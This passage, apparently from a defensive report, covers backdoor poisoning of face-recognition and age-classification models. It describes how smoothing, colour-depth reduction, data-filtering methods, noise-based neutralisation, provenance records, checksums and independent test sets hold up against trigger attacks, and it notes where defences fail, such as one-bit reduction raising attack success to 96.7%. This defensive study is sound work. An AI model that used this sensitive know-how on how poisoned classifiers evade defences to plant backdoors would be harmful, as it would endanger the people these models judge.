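With an 8-pixel window, the attack success rate fell by 36 points and clean accuracy by 8. Some owners may find the loss of accuracy worthwhile, but the attack still worked on nearly half the known people and almost all the strangers.

The difference between known people and strangers resembles the earlier results on transparency. If weak evidence for the correct answer explains both, smoothing might protect an age classifier less than it protected the recogniser. Smoothing could also remove fine wrinkles that are useful for estimating age. No published test on age seems to settle either point.

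Reducing colour depth to one bit lowered clean accuracy to 30.4% and raised the attack success rate to 96.7%. The reduction preserved the high-contrast trigger much better than it preserved the faces.

### Filtering the training data

A model's owner who has the training data can look for poisoned images before relying on the model. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) describes two common methods. Activation clustering records the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and groups images with similar outputs. The spectral signatures method searches the images' features for statistical outliers. Both assume that the network represents poisoned images differently from clean images with the same label.

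That assumption is risky when a class is as varied as "60 and over". If the class held 1,250 clean images, 300 of them showing people with glasses, and 100 poisoned images, a method that divides it into two groups might separate people with glasses from people without. Deleting the smaller group would remove 300 useful photographs and perhaps few of the poisoned ones. Accidental label errors are a further problem, since a child mislabelled as "60 and over" is also an outlier in the class.

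*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another kind of filter, anti-backdoor learning, which looks for images that the network fits unusually early in training. Honest labelling errors may be less of a problem here, because a network should learn a consistent trigger sooner than isolated wrong labels. Easily recognised faces, such as those of babies, could still cause false alarms because the network learns them early too.

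D-BR instead identifies poisoned images by their sensitivity to transformations. It was one of the methods that did much worse than expected when Zhu and colleagues added ordinary label errors to a poisoned dataset, so it may be a poor choice for age data.

Zelenkova and colleagues keep suspicious photographs instead of deleting them. They train a second network to recognise poisoned images and add random noise to the ones it flags, so that the face recogniser can still learn from the faces but not from the trigger. In their tests, this limited the attack success rate to at most 20% and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.4%. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) also neutralises triggers in face recognition with noise, but detects them with models that process images and text together. Keeping the photographs would be especially valuable for rare age ranges, which have few correctly labelled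 faces. But noise can't correct a false label, so a dirty-label image would still teach the classifier the wrong age.

### Practical checks

Several of these defences become more useful when the owner has something trustworthy to compare the model with. The cheapest safeguard is a record of where the data and the model came from. For each training image, the record would list who supplied and labelled it and whether anyone edited it later. If an investigation finds 50 suspicious photographs, the owner can then check whether they came from one contributor. For a downloaded model, the owner can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the original publisher lists. A mismatch would expose the kind of altered copy that Liu and colleagues' attacker republishes, but the check would not help if the publisher was the attacker.

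The owner also needs a test set that the suppliers of the training data and the model have never handled. Age labels should come from verified birth dates and the dates of the photographs, because estimated ages would add errors. The set needs enough faces to give separate results for each age range and for people with glasses, beards, heavy makeup and other features that could resemble a trigger.

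The owner doesn't know the attacker's target, but can measure the no-trigger target rate on this set for every class and compare the results with those of a clean model trained on similar data to see which rates are normal. If the clean model assigns 6% of younger people to "60 and over" and the suspect model assigns 20%, the owner has good reason to investigate, even without knowing what the trigger looks like.

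Small groups make these rates uncertain. For a measured rate b on n faces, the margin of error is roughly:

±2 × √(b(1 − b) / n)

With b = 5%, the margin is about 1.4 points for 1,000 faces and 6 points for 50. A result based on 50 people with beards could therefore miss a real problem or suggest one that doesn't exist.

A normal no-trigger target rate does not show that a model is free of backdoors, because a well-made backdoor may leave ordinary predictions almost unchanged. Published tests of an attack or a defence should still report this rate beside the attack success rate, for each source age range and before and after any repair. If a repair lowers the attack success rate on an age classifier from 85% to 40%, the no-trigger target rate helps show whether the remaining 40% comes from a backdoor that still works or from ordinary errors unrelated to the trigger.
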